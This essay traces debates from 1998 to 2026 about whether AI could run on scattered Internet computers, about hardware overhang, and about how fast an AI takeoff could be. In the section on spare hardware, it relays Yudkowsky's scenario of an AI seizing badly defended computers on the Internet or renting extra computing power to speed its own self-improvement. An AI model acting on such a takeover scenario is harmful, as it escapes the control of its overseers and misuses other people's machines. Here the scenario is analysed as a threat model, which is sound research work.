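Training can work over slow links partly because its examples are independent. While one batch of text is travelling between two machines in the Pluralis network, both can work on other batches. A language model that is writing or reasoning has to finish each token before it starts the next. If a model were split across seven machines with a delay of a tenth of a second between them, each token would take at least 0.7 seconds, and a line of reasoning 10,000 tokens long would take about two hours. The machines could work on many other lines of reasoning in the meantime.

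Yudkowsky had described this trade-off, saying an AI on the Internet could have very large slow thoughts or many small fast ones. This limitation is a problem for an AI that is supposed to become superintelligent within hours, unless it can make progress by trying many things at once.

Some AI training does work like that. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect improved an existing 32-billion-parameter model by having scattered machines generate attempts at problems. A program scored the attempts, and a smaller group of machines used the scores to update the model. The scattered machines could use a copy of the model that was a few updates out of date, so they rarely had to wait. According to Epoch AI, they did four times as much computing as the machines that updated the model. Goertzel had proposed a similar division of work in 2001.

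### AlphaFold and the problem Rogers called intractable

Rogers had offered protein folding as a problem that was arguably intractable even with all the computers on the Internet. His claim had some theoretical support. Finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is NP-hard, as *Citizen Science in European Research Infrastructures* (2024) notes, so nobody expects a method that is fast in every case. But natural proteins are not the worst cases, because they evolved to fold reliably, and many do so in a fraction of a second.

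Brute force did bring poor returns in Rosetta@home, another volunteer project, which predicted protein structures by generating many candidates for each protein. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) reports that ten times as much computing improved its predictions by 3 percent on the hardest proteins and by 8 percent on those of medium difficulty. At that rate, a thousand times as much computing would improve predictions for the hardest proteins by about 9 percent.

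AlphaFold 2 succeeded at predicting protein structures by learning from examples. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (John Jumper and colleagues, 2021) describes its results in the 2020 round of CASP, a contest in which teams predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. Jumper and colleagues trained it for about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips, which could together perform at most about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

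That is almost the same as the 7.6 × 10¹⁵ that the Internet of 2001 would have supplied at SETI@home's rate, so the Internet already had roughly enough raw computing power. But nobody knew the method, and laboratories had determined only about 15,000 protein structures, against some 170,000 by 2020. Connections were also too slow. AlphaFold 2 has about 93 million parameters, and a 56-kilobit modem would have needed 15 hours to send one full set of changes to them.

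AlphaFold predicts only a protein's final shape, while Folding@home simulates how the protein folds into that shape and how it moves afterwards. In 2020 Zimmerman and colleagues used Folding@home to simulate the opening of the coronavirus's spike protein, and found that it opened much further than laboratory images had shown. They also found more than 50 hidden pockets in the virus's proteins that drugs might target. Simulations of protein motion can still use as much computing as people can supply.

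This supports Yudkowsky's view that a better method can matter more than a bigger computer. It gives less support to his scenario, in which a new AI works out protein folding and has nanotechnology within days. AlphaFold needed decades of laboratory results, and an AI in 2001 would have had less than a tenth of them. It would also have had to solve the reverse problem of finding a protein that folds into a chosen shape. Folding@home's sister project, Genome@home, was already working on this. It used more than 3,000 processors for 62 days to design 187,342 protein sequences, all for shapes that already existed in nature.

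### Redesign by people and redesign by the program

Rogers's broadest claim was that slow, scattered computers are unsuitable for "essentially *every* plausible AI architecture". The language models trained over the Internet show that this is false, at least for training. These models are large neural networks, the kind of program that Yudkowsky had set aside as unlike a real AI.

Yudkowsky had also argued that if a human being could write distributed code at all, a reasonably mature seed AI could easily adapt itself to the Internet. People have now written such code for training neural networks, so there were workable methods for an AI to find. But DiLoCo appeared 22 years after the argument, and its inventors were experts at one of the world's best-equipped AI companies who already had a working network design. None of the networks that they and later researchers trained chose how to divide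 its own training.

Finney's circular problem therefore remains, since an AI might still need the Internet's computing power before it was clever enough to use it. People avoided this problem because they were already intelligent and could test their ideas on fast machines. We cannot infer from their success how capable a program must be to do the same, or whether it would take hours or decades.

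The measured losses do not limit such a program either. DiLoCo and its successors mostly keep the standard network and change how it trains, because their makers want a model as good as one trained in a data centre. A program that could redesign its whole mind might find a form that needs far less communication, or that no such form thinks as well.

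## Eugene Leitl's case for purpose-built hardware

Rogers thought the Internet's computers were too far apart to work as one mind. Eugene Leitl, who posted to the Extropians from a Munich university address, thought they were also the wrong kind of computer. Between 1998 and 2002 he argued that human-scale intelligence needs far more speed and memory than PCs could provide, arranged differently. He still thought an AI on suitable hardware would improve itself dangerously fast. In October 2000 he joked that Yudkowsky, as long as he lacked such hardware, was "below my radar screen".

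### Two bottlenecks

In the same message, Leitl said that AI had two bottlenecks: getting a machine with enough speed and memory, and finding a way to program it to act intelligently. He thought researchers had to solve the two problems together, because the hardware has to suit the programming method and the method has to allow for the time signals take to travel. He noted that most connections in the brain are local and very few are long.

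He therefore favoured cellular automata, the grids of simple cells that the CAM-Brain Machine also used. If each processor handles a cube of 100 × 100 × 100 cells, it updates a million cells, but only the 59,000 or so on the surface have neighbours on another processor, so it shares only about 6 percent of its data at each step. Doubling the number of processors doubles the number of cells without changing how much data each processor sends. Such a machine can keep growing without slowing down, unlike one running the jobs Rogers had in mind.

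Leitl sketched a machine that anyone with money could have built in 2000. A thousand signal-processing chips, each with about a megabyte of onboard memory, would fit into a large tower case and hold a billion cells. He guessed that the machine would update them about a hundred times a second, and thought it would have far more "kick" than the CAM-Brain Machine. But his figures come to 100 billion cell updates a second, fewer than the CAM-Brain Machine's 150 billion. The advantage would have come from buying ten or a hundred times as many chips, which he thought de Garis could have afforded, and from being able to reuse them if the first approach failed.

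Leitl proposed two stages. Researchers would first use existing computers to search for a general way of making digital systems act intelligently, taking hints from neuroscience and artificial life (the simulation of evolving creatures). The resulting system would then improve its own hardware and software together until it found the best combination. Leitl expected the system to manage this second stage by itself, and wanted people to approach it "very, very carefully".

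Existing machines were therefore good enough to run the search, but not the mind it was meant to find. Three days earlier, Leitl had written that below a certain threshold of hardware, "even provably optimal software" would not get beyond the human scale. He gave no figure for the threshold, so nobody could check which machines fell below it. He also wrote that "the Net as a whole is certainly adequate" and needed protection against worms, programs that spread from computer to computer. Yudkowsky told Spike Jones something similar seven months later. He and Leitl disagreed much more about how to get the software.

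### Evolving a mind instead of writing one

Yudkowsky intended to design and code a seed AI. In September 1999, Leitl replied to Billy Brown that "human-coded AI will never become relevant". He thought people could set the starting conditions, but that a mind was too complicated for them to write. Evolution requires no understanding of what it makes and had already produced human beings.

In May 2000, Leitl called evolution the only general method known to work. Because a random change to an ordinary program usually makes it crash, he would start by evolving "mutation functions", small programs that alter other programs. They would run inside a simulated computer, where crashes do no harm, and the search would discard those that kept producing broken code. Once it had found a good mutation function, later changes would be less destructive, and evolution could work on something more ambitious.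 Researchers would have to repeat this step for every new kind of hardware.

Leitl's best evidence came from circuits that a genetic algorithm evolves on an FPGA, as in the CAM-Brain Machine. De Garis (2001) called this "evolvable hardware" and hoped it would produce circuits too complex for human engineers to design. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit that could tell two tones apart. According to Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits*, he limited the circuit to 100 logic cells, gave it no clock to keep them in step, and started from fifty random configurations, none of which could do the task.

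Thompson's circuit was remarkably compact, but it depended on a part that seemed to be connected to nothing, and it worked only within a narrow range of temperatures. When Damien Sullivan raised this on the list in May 2001, Leitl answered that Thompson should have varied the temperature and the chip during the experiment, so that only robust circuits scored well. That would probably have helped, but the method still demands a lot of whoever writes the test, because evolution exploits whatever the test leaves out. In July 1998, Leitl had suggested that the goal could be as informal as "I want a filet mignon". A test for general intelligence would be much harder to write than a test for telling two tones apart, and Leitl admitted in 2000 that evolved circuits did not yet scale to complex tasks.

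Evolution also needs an enormous number of trials, which is why Leitl cared so much about speed. In May 2001, Rogers said there was "no magic in evolvable hardware". He argued that an ordinary processor could do all the same things in software, and asked for a single exception. Leitl answered that the difference was speed. He said an AI that took a million years to say "Hello, world!" would be hard to recognise as one. He also wanted to replay a billion years of evolution, and to do that in ten years, a machine would have to run 100 million times faster than nature.

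Rogers replied that FPGAs had few advantages over ordinary chips with the same number of transistors, except in niche markets. He was right about the FPGAs and that hardware doesn't change what a program can compute in principle. But hardware does change how long the program takes, and a search for a mind is no use if it takes a million years instead of one.

### Processors that wait for memory

Leitl thought the main fault of ordinary computers was that their processors were idle too much of the time. A PC keeps most of its data in separate memory chips, and the connection to them carries a limited amount per second. In June 1998, Leitl noted that AMD's new K6-2 processor could do 1.3 billion operations a second but receive at most 0.8 billion bytes a second from memory. That is 200 million four-byte numbers a second, so a program that used each number once would keep the processor busy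 only 15 percent of the time.

Many programs avoid this by working for a while on a small amount of data, which the processor keeps in nearby memory. A simulated brain can't do that as easily, because it has to look up the strength of every active connection at every step.

Leitl wanted to put the memory on the same chip as the processor, linked by a connection about a thousand bits wide. He would replace the one complicated processor with hundreds of simple ones, each with its own small memory. In June 1999, he estimated that a useful processor needed only about 30,000 transistors and could work with a megabit of memory, or 128 kilobytes. He thought a factory could make 500 to 1,000 of them for about $500.

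Memory came up again in April 2002, in an exchange between Leitl and Mike Linksvayer. Linksvayer wrote that software was by far the bigger challenge. He said computers were already a thousand times faster than in the mid-1980s, when AI had last been fashionable, and asked what another factor of a thousand would make possible. Leitl replied: "Memory bandwidth went up by 10^3 since 1985? Wow." Linksvayer (2002) explained that he had meant processor speed. He put the improvement on STREAM, a standard test of how fast a computer can move data to and from memory, at about a hundredfold, which he considered "not shabby".

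On these figures, processor speed doubled about every 20 months and memory bandwidth about every 31. If memory could just keep up with processors in 1985, a processor in 2002 would have spent nine-tenths of its time waiting for data. Leitl had found a real exaggeration, but a hundredfold improvement in memory bandwidth had still not produced an AI, so Linksvayer's question remained.

Leitl wrote that the first use for a lot of computing power is to find out how to use it. He argued that clever approaches depend on clever people, who are scarce, while more power lets researchers get away with "stupid brute-force approaches". Linksvayer objected that someone still has to design a brute-force approach that does something useful. He thought it was clear how to get better hardware but far from clear how to get adequate software.

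Leitl's answer has held up well. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that use more computing power eventually outperform methods built on human insight. But Linksvayer was also right that such methods need designing, and researchers took decades to find the ones that now work.

### Reconfigurable chips and dedicated ones

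In June 1999, Leitl argued with a list member who signed himself Mark about why the industry had not built the kind of computer Leitl favored. Leitl (1999), in *COMP: Moore's Law*, complained that Intel had perpetuated an "insanely braindead" design and that nobody would take the risk of replacing it. He wanted reconfigurable chips, memory on the chip, and "wafer-scale" computers, which use a whole disc of silicon instead of cutting it into many chips. The only truly innovative design he knew of was the graphics chip for Sony's forthcoming PlayStation 2.

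Mark asked whether Leitl would accept running ten times slower than dedicated hardware. Leitl answered that reconfigurable hardware was faster than all-purpose hardware. Both could be right, because Mark was comparing reconfigurable hardware with a chip designed for one task, and Leitl was comparing it with an ordinary processor. According to an article in ACM Queue, a processor that follows instructions gives up speed and energy efficiency to make engineers more productive. A reconfigurable chip recovers some of that efficiency, but it needs extra circuitry so that its wiring can change. In 2007 Ian Kuon and Jonathan Rose found that circuits on an FPGA, a type of reconfigurable chip, took about 35 times the area of dedicated ones and ran three to five times slower.

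Mark's stronger argument was historical. He had worked with Transputers, cheap processors that were supposed to lead to massively parallel computers, and said there had been few tasks on which many small processors beat one big one. He said writing software for 500 processors would be "a monumental task". The company Anamartic had also tried to sell wafer-scale memory, but had to test every wafer and work out how to link the good parts and avoid the bad ones.

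Leitl conceded that FPGAs were "certainly not exactly the best way" to make hardware reconfigurable. To deal with faulty wafers, he proposed a small program that starts on one working processor, tests its neighbours, copies itself across the wafer and routes messages around the dead parts. He blamed the remaining obstacles on the inertia of programmers, the industry and the market, and denied that they were technical.

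But he also estimated that developing on-chip memory would cost several billion dollars and wafer-scale computers at least as much again, and that "hordes of programmers" would need training. No company had an obvious reason to spend so much on a machine that ran existing software no faster than a PC. So Mark was probably right about what anyone could sell in 1999, even if Leitl was right about the physics.

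### Hixson's 125 processors

In September 2001, Charles Hixson defended ordinary hardware. He had recently recalled that a seed AI needed only 32 processors, and he thought the hardware would be ready before the software. He doubted that anyone would develop a general-purpose AI on special-purpose hardware, though he thought the AI, once built, might choose such hardware for some functions. He imagined putting four plug-in boards into a PC, linking five such PCs for $25,000, and then linking five of those groups. By his count, this would make 125 processors, all running Linux. At two billion operations a second each, their combined speed would have been one four-hundredth of Moravec's estimate for a brain.

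Leitl replied that AI on current hardware was too slow, and compared Hixson's plan to choosing the best wood for an abacus. He repeated his objection to processors that share one connection. A Beowulf cluster could grow to several thousand machines, but beyond that, power, cooling and breakdowns would become the main problems. He agreed that mass-produced computers were the best buy in 2001 and might remain so for another decade. After that, he expected special-purpose hardware to become unavoidable.

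Rogers offered a simpler explanation than inertia. A computer and operating system built for massive parallelism would run "like a dog" with a single processor, which was all almost everybody had. Manufacturers could sell large systems more cheaply by combining copies of existing machines. People didn't expect to run the kind of program Leitl wanted, so no one designed for it.

### Molecular electronics and the speed of a takeoff

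Leitl expected circuits made of single molecules to replace silicon. In May 2001, he argued that chip architecture would change at the same time. Each additional transistor was adding less performance, so designers would eventually have to try a different architecture, a shift he thought would take at least a decade. The new chips would consist of many small, identical parts that could reconfigure themselves around faults. Molecular circuits would need this ability because they would at first be full of faults.

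Leitl thought a 30-centimetre silicon wafer could hold almost a billion automaton cells, each about ten micrometres across. Molecular cells a micrometre across would allow a hundred times as many, and stacking them in three dimensions would fit a trillion into a sugar cube. *Moletronics* (2002) reports that the American defence research agency DARPA also saw the potential for much denser hardware, with a trillion switches per square centimetre, up to a million times the density of chips at the time.

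He was more cautious about the difficulties. When chemists in Los Angeles announced a molecular switch, Leitl (2000), in *UCLA Chemists Proceed Toward Molecular Computers*, objected to the word "breakthrough". He wrote that nobody knew how to make molecules assemble themselves into large designed circuits, and that until then even the best switch would be "a featureless coloured goo in a flask". He expected molecular memories in ten to fifteen years and working computers later.

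If an AI has to wait for new hardware, it can take off only as fast as somebody can make that hardware. If it needs a thousand times more than it starts with, the stock of suitable machines has to double about ten times. This takes ten years if the stock doubles every year. With factories that could each build a copy of themselves in a day, it would take ten days.

*Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) described such a factory. A single molecular fabricator placing a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to make a gram of material, so Phoenix's design combined huge numbers of them. Each fabricator builds a block 200 nanometres wide, and machinery joins eight blocks into a larger one, then joins eight of those, and so on. A factory about a metre across would make eight five-centimetre blocks in a cycle lasting hours. One of the smallest blocks could contain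 a simple processor comparable to Intel's 8086 of 1978, so the eight large blocks would have room for about 10¹⁷ such processors, though powering and cooling that many would be a separate problem.

Phoenix thought the factory could build copies of itself, but he assumed a working fabricator, which nobody had made. He did not estimate how long it would take to get from the first fabricator to a full-sized factory, because nobody could predict how long debugging and redesign would take. A blogger writing as selenite0 thought the basic design could work, but that it would need a lot of supporting infrastructure and could not copy itself nearly as fast as Phoenix thought.

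J. Storrs Hall had designed self-copying factories, but he did not think AI development depended on them. In *Architectural Considerations for Self-Replicating Manufacturing Systems*, he had noted the lack of "even one detailed design" for a physical machine that could copy itself. Hall (2006) argued in *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* that runaway AI might be the first of the big problems to arrive, since it "doesn't require full molecular manufacturing". The essay was one of eleven that the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology announced in *New nanotechnology analysis* (2006), as part of a project on the effects of molecular manufacturing.

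Hall based his argument on how much computing power buyers could afford. Estimates of the power needed for a human-equivalent machine ranged from 10 to 10,000 trillion operations per second, depending on how closely it had to imitate the brain. Hall reckoned that $1,000 would not buy even the lower figure until the 2010s, but that a good decision-maker would be worth at least a million dollars to a corporation. A million dollars bought one trillion operations per second in 2000 and would buy a thousand trillion in 2010. At that rate of growth, it bought about 60 trillion in 2006, so he concluded that the hardware was already sufficient for an AI with clever enough software. Nanotechnology would help by keeping Moore's law going and improving brain scanners.

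Hall set the lower limit at a tenth of Moravec's estimate, but a factor of ten on his curve amounts to only about three years. Leitl's objection is more serious, because Hall counted operations but said nothing about how quickly a million-dollar machine could fetch its data.

Leitl expected molecular manufacturing to make a takeoff very fast. In 1998 he thought that a desktop device would soon be enough to start a self-copying molecular machine, and that even a fledgling superintelligence could do this within days. In May 2002, after Robert Bradbury questioned whether a fast takeoff made sense in the physical world, Leitl agreed that there were "clearly kinetic limits to the rate of growth". Matter takes time to move, and some technologies might need the energy of a whole star. He still thought, however, that dimming the Sun would not take many years.

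### The chips the industry built

Leitl predicted the timing of the change in architecture well. Processor clock speeds stopped climbing around 2005, and manufacturers began putting several processors on each chip. Nvidia opened its graphics chips to general programming in 2007. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used two gaming cards to train the image-recognition network that set off the current boom in neural networks. By 2015 Google was running chips designed for neural networks in its data centres, and the most capable AI systems now depend on such chips. Hixson was wrong about that, although the boom began on mass-market hardware.

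A modern chip factory takes years to build, and a wafer takes about three months to go through it, so an AI that depended on such factories for more chips would have to wait at least three months.

Memory is still a constraint, and by one measure the problem Leitl complained about has become much worse.

| Chip | Operations per second | Bytes per second from memory | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
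| AMD K6-2 (1998) | 1.3 × 10⁹ | 0.8 × 10⁹ | 1.6 |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 8 × 10¹² | 250 |

Suppose a language model has 70 billion parameters of two bytes each and runs on one B200. To produce one token for one user, the chip must fetch all 140 billion bytes, which takes 17.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes only 0.07 milliseconds, so the processors are idle more than 99 percent of the time. Companies reduce this idle time by serving hundreds of users at once, because the chip can then use each parameter it fetches for all of them. This produces more answers in total but doesn't speed up any individual answer.

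Chipmakers have adopted much of what Leitl proposed. The B200's memory sits in stacks beside the processors, and each stack has a connection 1,024 bits wide, the width he had in mind in 1999. The Californian company Cerebras has sold wafer-scale computers since 2019. Its 2024 model has 900,000 small processors with about 48 kilobytes of memory each, and it routes messages around faulty processors. It can read its memory more than 2,000 times faster than a B200.

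But the whole wafer holds only 44 gigabytes, less than a quarter of the memory attached to one B200, so the 70-billion-parameter model would not fit on it at two bytes per parameter. Mark had raised this difficulty in 1999, saying in a passage Leitl quoted that any reasonable amount of memory "bloats the die size". Most AI chips still keep the bulk of their memory separate. Mark was also right about reconfigurable chips, since FPGAs do only a small share of AI work.

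Molecular electronics never replaced silicon. In 1998 Leitl thought that features of about 0.1 micrometres were probably the limit for conventional chipmaking, but manufacturers passed that size within a few years. *Nanotechnology-inspired Information Processing Systems of the Future* (2020) notes that the switches and memory cells of silicon chips themselves shrank to the nanoscale. The B200 has about 13 billion transistors per square centimetre, but DARPA had hoped for nearly 80 times that density from molecular electronics.

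Leitl was half right about software. Much as he predicted, nobody wrote the billions of parameters in a modern language model by hand, and nobody fully understands what they do. But he wrote in 2000 that he saw nothing "beyond evolutionary algorithms" that could produce complex, adaptable systems, and evolutionary algorithms didn't produce these parameters. Each trial in an evolutionary search shows only how well the altered program did. Ordinary training calculates a useful change to every parameter at once, which is a huge advantage when there are billions of them.

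Leitl was most clearly right that hardware and programming method shape each other. The transformer replaced older networks such as the LSTM partly because it can process all the words of a training passage at once, which suits a graphics chip, while an LSTM has to process them in order. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that research ideas often win because they fit the machines available at the time. Leitl wanted a search for the best combination of hardware and programming method. Instead, researchers found programs that suited chips made for video games, and chipmakers then adapted the chips to those programs.

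## Spare hardware as a reason to expect a sudden takeoff, 2008–2026

Leitl thought AI would have to wait for better hardware, while Yudkowsky thought people were accumulating hardware they did not know how to use, so the right program could immediately take advantage of years of unused progress. He developed this argument in late 2008, when he and Hanson resumed their disagreement on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson and colleagues later collected the exchange in a book, which includes guest posts by Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller.

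### An AI that finds more computers

Yudkowsky described an AI running on a thousand processors and improving itself so slowly that it would need fifty years to make the changes it already has in mind. It then studies the code that runs the Internet and takes over all the badly defended computers. Alternatively, it finds paid work in unlimited demand and rents far more computing power than the work uses.

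Either way, the AI is no cleverer than before. Yudkowsky guessed that ten thousand times as much computing power might make it improve only ten times faster. The fifty years would then become five, which is still a slow takeoff. For a faster one, the new hardware has to start a chain reaction. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile. Each neutron behaves as before, but it has more uranium to pass through, so it is more likely to release other neutrons. In the same way, each improvement to the AI's code would apply to ten thousand times as much hardware, and so help it find more improvements.

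The comparison explains how extra hardware could turn a slow process into an explosive one. It doesn't show that a tenfold gain would be enough, because that depends on how close the AI already was to the threshold. Yudkowsky agreed that more hardware could not make up for a bad design. He would not fear CYC, Lenat's collection of everyday knowledge, even on a computer the size of the Moon. Leitl had made much the same point in 2001, also using the Moon as an example. Yudkowsky did not discuss here the slow connections that had occupied the Extropians in 2001.

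Yudkowsky had a new answer to Vinge's rule that software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Chess players seem to rise steadily in rank as they study more hours, while a program that searches blindly needs exponentially more computing for the same rise. He attributed the difference to understanding, since Kasparov had learned the regularities of chess and Deep Blue had to search through the moves. He also pointed to evolution, which had made human brains about three times as large as those of other primates our size, and he saw no sign that the returns had diminished. He admitted that such analogies were risky. But he noted that brains had taken about five million years to grow fivefold, and argued that an AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

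In the same discussion, Yudkowsky used "hardware overhang" in a narrower sense, based on the difference in speed between processors and neurons. A processor of 2008 took two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second. Anything a brain does in one second therefore takes about a hundred successive steps, however many neurons work in parallel. He suspected that much of this parallel work only compensates for the slowness of neurons. If so, a well-designed program on a medium-sized cluster might think much faster than a person, even with less total computing power.

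Current systems use little of that difference. A language model with 70 billion parameters typically has 80 layers, or successive stages of calculation. At 57 tokens a second, the maximum for a single user on one B200 chip, it computes about 4,600 layers a second. That is 46 times a neuron's rate, whereas Yudkowsky's comparison had suggested a factor of 20 million.

### Emulated engineers

Hanson preferred to argue from brain emulation, which he thought he understood better. A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. He expected the first one to be very expensive to run. He thought its owners would quickly cut the cost by several orders of magnitude, after which further savings would be hard to find. He could not see how the leading project would be much more than a year ahead of its rivals.

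Shulman thought a leader with such a head start could scan its own best engineers, run many copies of them at high speed, and have them improve the emulation software. Every gain in efficiency would let the same computers run more engineers. This avoids a weakness in Yudkowsky's scenario, where a program much stupider than its makers has to work out how to improve itself, because the emulated engineers already know how the emulation works.

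Hanson expected emulations to change the world quickly, with the economy doubling in months instead of well over a decade. But he expected many firms to share in the growth, and he objected to the idea that one AI could outgrow everyone else in a week. To grow a billionfold in a week, an AI would need about thirty doublings, or one every 5.6 hours. A ten-thousandfold increase in hardware supplies only about 13 of them. Spare computers could therefore start the process Yudkowsky described, but better software would have to supply most of the remaining 17 or so doublings.

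### Why a later arrival might be sharper

In October 2010, Shulman, by then at the Singularity Institute, and Anders Sandberg presented a more general version of the argument at a philosophy conference in Munich. Their paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), began with a forecast they attributed to Moravec, Vinge and others. In this forecast, computers more powerful than the brain would become cheap within a few decades, the software would follow within another two decades, and human-level AI would therefore probably arrive before 2060. Critics such as Lanier usually disputed the prediction about software. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would happen if the critics were right and the software came late.

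*Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg 2010) summarised their answer the day after the talk. If AI arrives as soon as hardware permits, the first one will use nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, so they will be unable to run more copies. Growth will at first be limited by the pace of new hardware. If the software takes decades longer, hardware will have improved, and the owners can run many copies, or a much faster one, almost immediately.

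Suppose a project can first afford enough hardware to run one human-level AI in year 0, and the amount of hardware its budget buys doubles every two years. After *t* years, it can run 2 to the power of *t*/2 copies.

| Software arrives | Copies on the first day | Copies ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 1 | 32 |
| Year 10 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Year 20 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| Year 30 | 32,768 | about 1 million |

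In every case where the software exists by year 20, the project can run 1,024 copies that year. A delay in the software removes the years when only a few AIs would have existed and people could have found out how they behave, but it doesn't increase the number of AIs that the world can support at a given date. Sandberg considered a late, sharp arrival dangerous for this reason, and because a sudden breakthrough would reward whoever moved first and cut corners on safety. He thought it was hard to argue coherently for a singularity that was both late and smooth.

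Sandberg's own explanation of why software would arrive late makes the jump less certain. He thought AI advanced slowly because it depended on rare insights, and because researchers had to wait for the result of one experiment before designing the next. Ten thousand people working for one year probably could not match a thousand people working for ten. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had grown far less. If ten times as many human researchers hardly help, a thousand copies of an AI researcher may not help much either. Faster copies would be more useful, at least until they had to wait for experimental results.

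The argument also assumes that human-level software arrives all at once. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that an AI moderately good at improving AI would come before one that was very good at it. If weaker programs are already worth running, people will use the spare hardware before human-level software exists, so progress can be gradual even if human-level AI comes late.

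### The meanings of "overhang"

Yudkowsky used the term "hardware overhang" in December 2008 without defining it, so he may have expected readers to know it already. By 2010 Sandberg was using it to mean spare capacity to run copies, and Bostrom brought it to a wider audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines it as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software.

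*Computing overhang*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki, gives an example from outside AI. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became about 43 million times faster at solving a standard production-planning problem. Better hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms a factor of 43,000. A 1988 computer running the 2003 algorithms would therefore have been 43 times faster than a 2003 computer running the 1988 algorithms. The 1988 hardware could have solved this problem far faster than anyone then knew how to, though we can't tell from one problem how common such cases are.

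Researchers later gave the term several definitions, according to the forum post *Taboo "compute overhang"*, which suggests using it, if at all, for the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. Such an overhang can appear without any new idea. For example, if governments halted large training runs for five years while factories kept making chips, developers could afterwards train a much larger model than the last one.

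The difference matters because people have used the argument to justify building AI sooner. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (February 2023), OpenAI said that shorter timelines would probably mean a slower takeoff, because there would be less of a compute overhang. This is close to Sandberg's conclusion. But the argument conflicts with attempts to expand the supply of chips, and a year later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was seeking trillions of dollars to do that.

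### Training costs and running costs

Sandberg assumed that a project able to build an AI early would have only enough hardware to run it. That assumption does not hold for machine learning, because training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, and running the model takes about two. Suppose a cluster trains a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens in *T* seconds. Its speed must be 6*ND*/*T* operations per second, so when it switches to running the model it can process:

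(6*ND*/*T*) / 2*N* = 3*D*/*T* tokens per second

The size of the model cancels out of this formula. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in about 54 days, so by the formula its cluster could process 9.5 million tokens a second. If each copy produces ten words a second, or about 13 tokens, the cluster could run 730,000 copies.

Chips generate text less efficiently than they train models because they spend so much time waiting for data from memory. In 2025 DeepSeek reported that an eight-chip server generated about 14,800 tokens a second in normal use. At that rate, the 256 servers in the training cluster would produce 3.8 million tokens a second, enough for about 290,000 copies. Eth and Davidson (2025) similarly estimated in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that anyone with enough computing power to train a leading model could probably run hundreds of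 thousands of copies of it.

They expected the number of copies a cluster could run to reach many millions within a few years. The most efficient way to use more computing for training is to increase the model's size and the amount of text in equal proportion, so a hundred times as much computing can train a model ten times larger on ten times as much text. If training takes the same amount of time, the cluster can then run ten times as many copies.

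Sandberg's two cases therefore merge, and an early arrival is no longer a reason to expect a gradual takeoff. Developers can create an AI as soon as they have enough hardware to train it, rather than decades later, and still have a great deal of spare capacity when they finish.

The surplus could be much smaller than the number of copies suggests. Recent models do better when they use more computing power on each problem, and the first AI to match expert researchers might need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Eth and Davidson note that ten million copies would then do only as much as a few thousand people. They also estimate that the efficiency of running AI doubles about every six months. At that pace, a thousandfold gain would take five years, unless the AIs themselves sped up the work.

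### Whether software can improve fast enough by itself

Eth and Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought, examined whether AI progress could keep accelerating without new hardware. They assumed an AI that could do everything researchers at a leading AI company do.

In their simplest example, one such AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AIs. If the next doubling requires six papers and the one after that requires eighteen, two AIs take three months to complete the first and four AIs take four and a half months to complete the second, so progress slows down. But if those doublings require only three papers and four and a half papers, they take 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, so progress speeds up. If this pattern continued forever, efficiency would become infinite after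 eight months. Physical limits would stop it long before then, but nobody knows how far away they are.

A quantity called *r* separates the two cases. It is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of the total research effort ever spent on it. One doubling of software therefore multiplies that total by 2 to the power of 1/*r*, and each successive doubling takes this many times as much work as the last. Since the number of AI researchers has meanwhile doubled, the time needed changes by a factor of:

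2^(1/*r*) / 2

When *r* is 1, the factor is 1 and every doubling takes equally long. When *r* is greater than 1, each doubling is shorter than the one before. The ideas on Hanson's list get harder to find, while Yudkowsky's AI gets better at finding them. The formula includes both effects, and *r* measures which is stronger.

Researchers can estimate *r* from human research. Eth and Davidson relied largely on a study by Epoch AI, which compared how fast efficiency grew in several fields with how fast research effort grew. The table applies the formula to those estimates, assuming the first doubling takes a month.

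| Field | Estimate of *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 19% longer | 25 months |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 6% shorter | 7.7 months |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 18% shorter | 4.8 months |
| Learning to play games (use of data) | 1.6 | 23% shorter | 4.0 months |
| Logic-puzzle solvers | 3.5 | 39% shorter | 2.5 months |

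Even the chess figure gives ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, in about two years. An *r* below 1 does not rule out a period of very fast progress.

Eth and Davidson think image recognition is the most relevant of these fields, but its plausible range for *r*, 0.8 to 2.4, includes both outcomes. Their overall guess for AI software is higher, roughly 1 to 4, partly because they allow for improvements made after the main training and for new abilities that efficiency figures leave out. They think each of these might double *r*. Adjusting upward is reasonable, but the adjustments rest more on judgement than on measurement.

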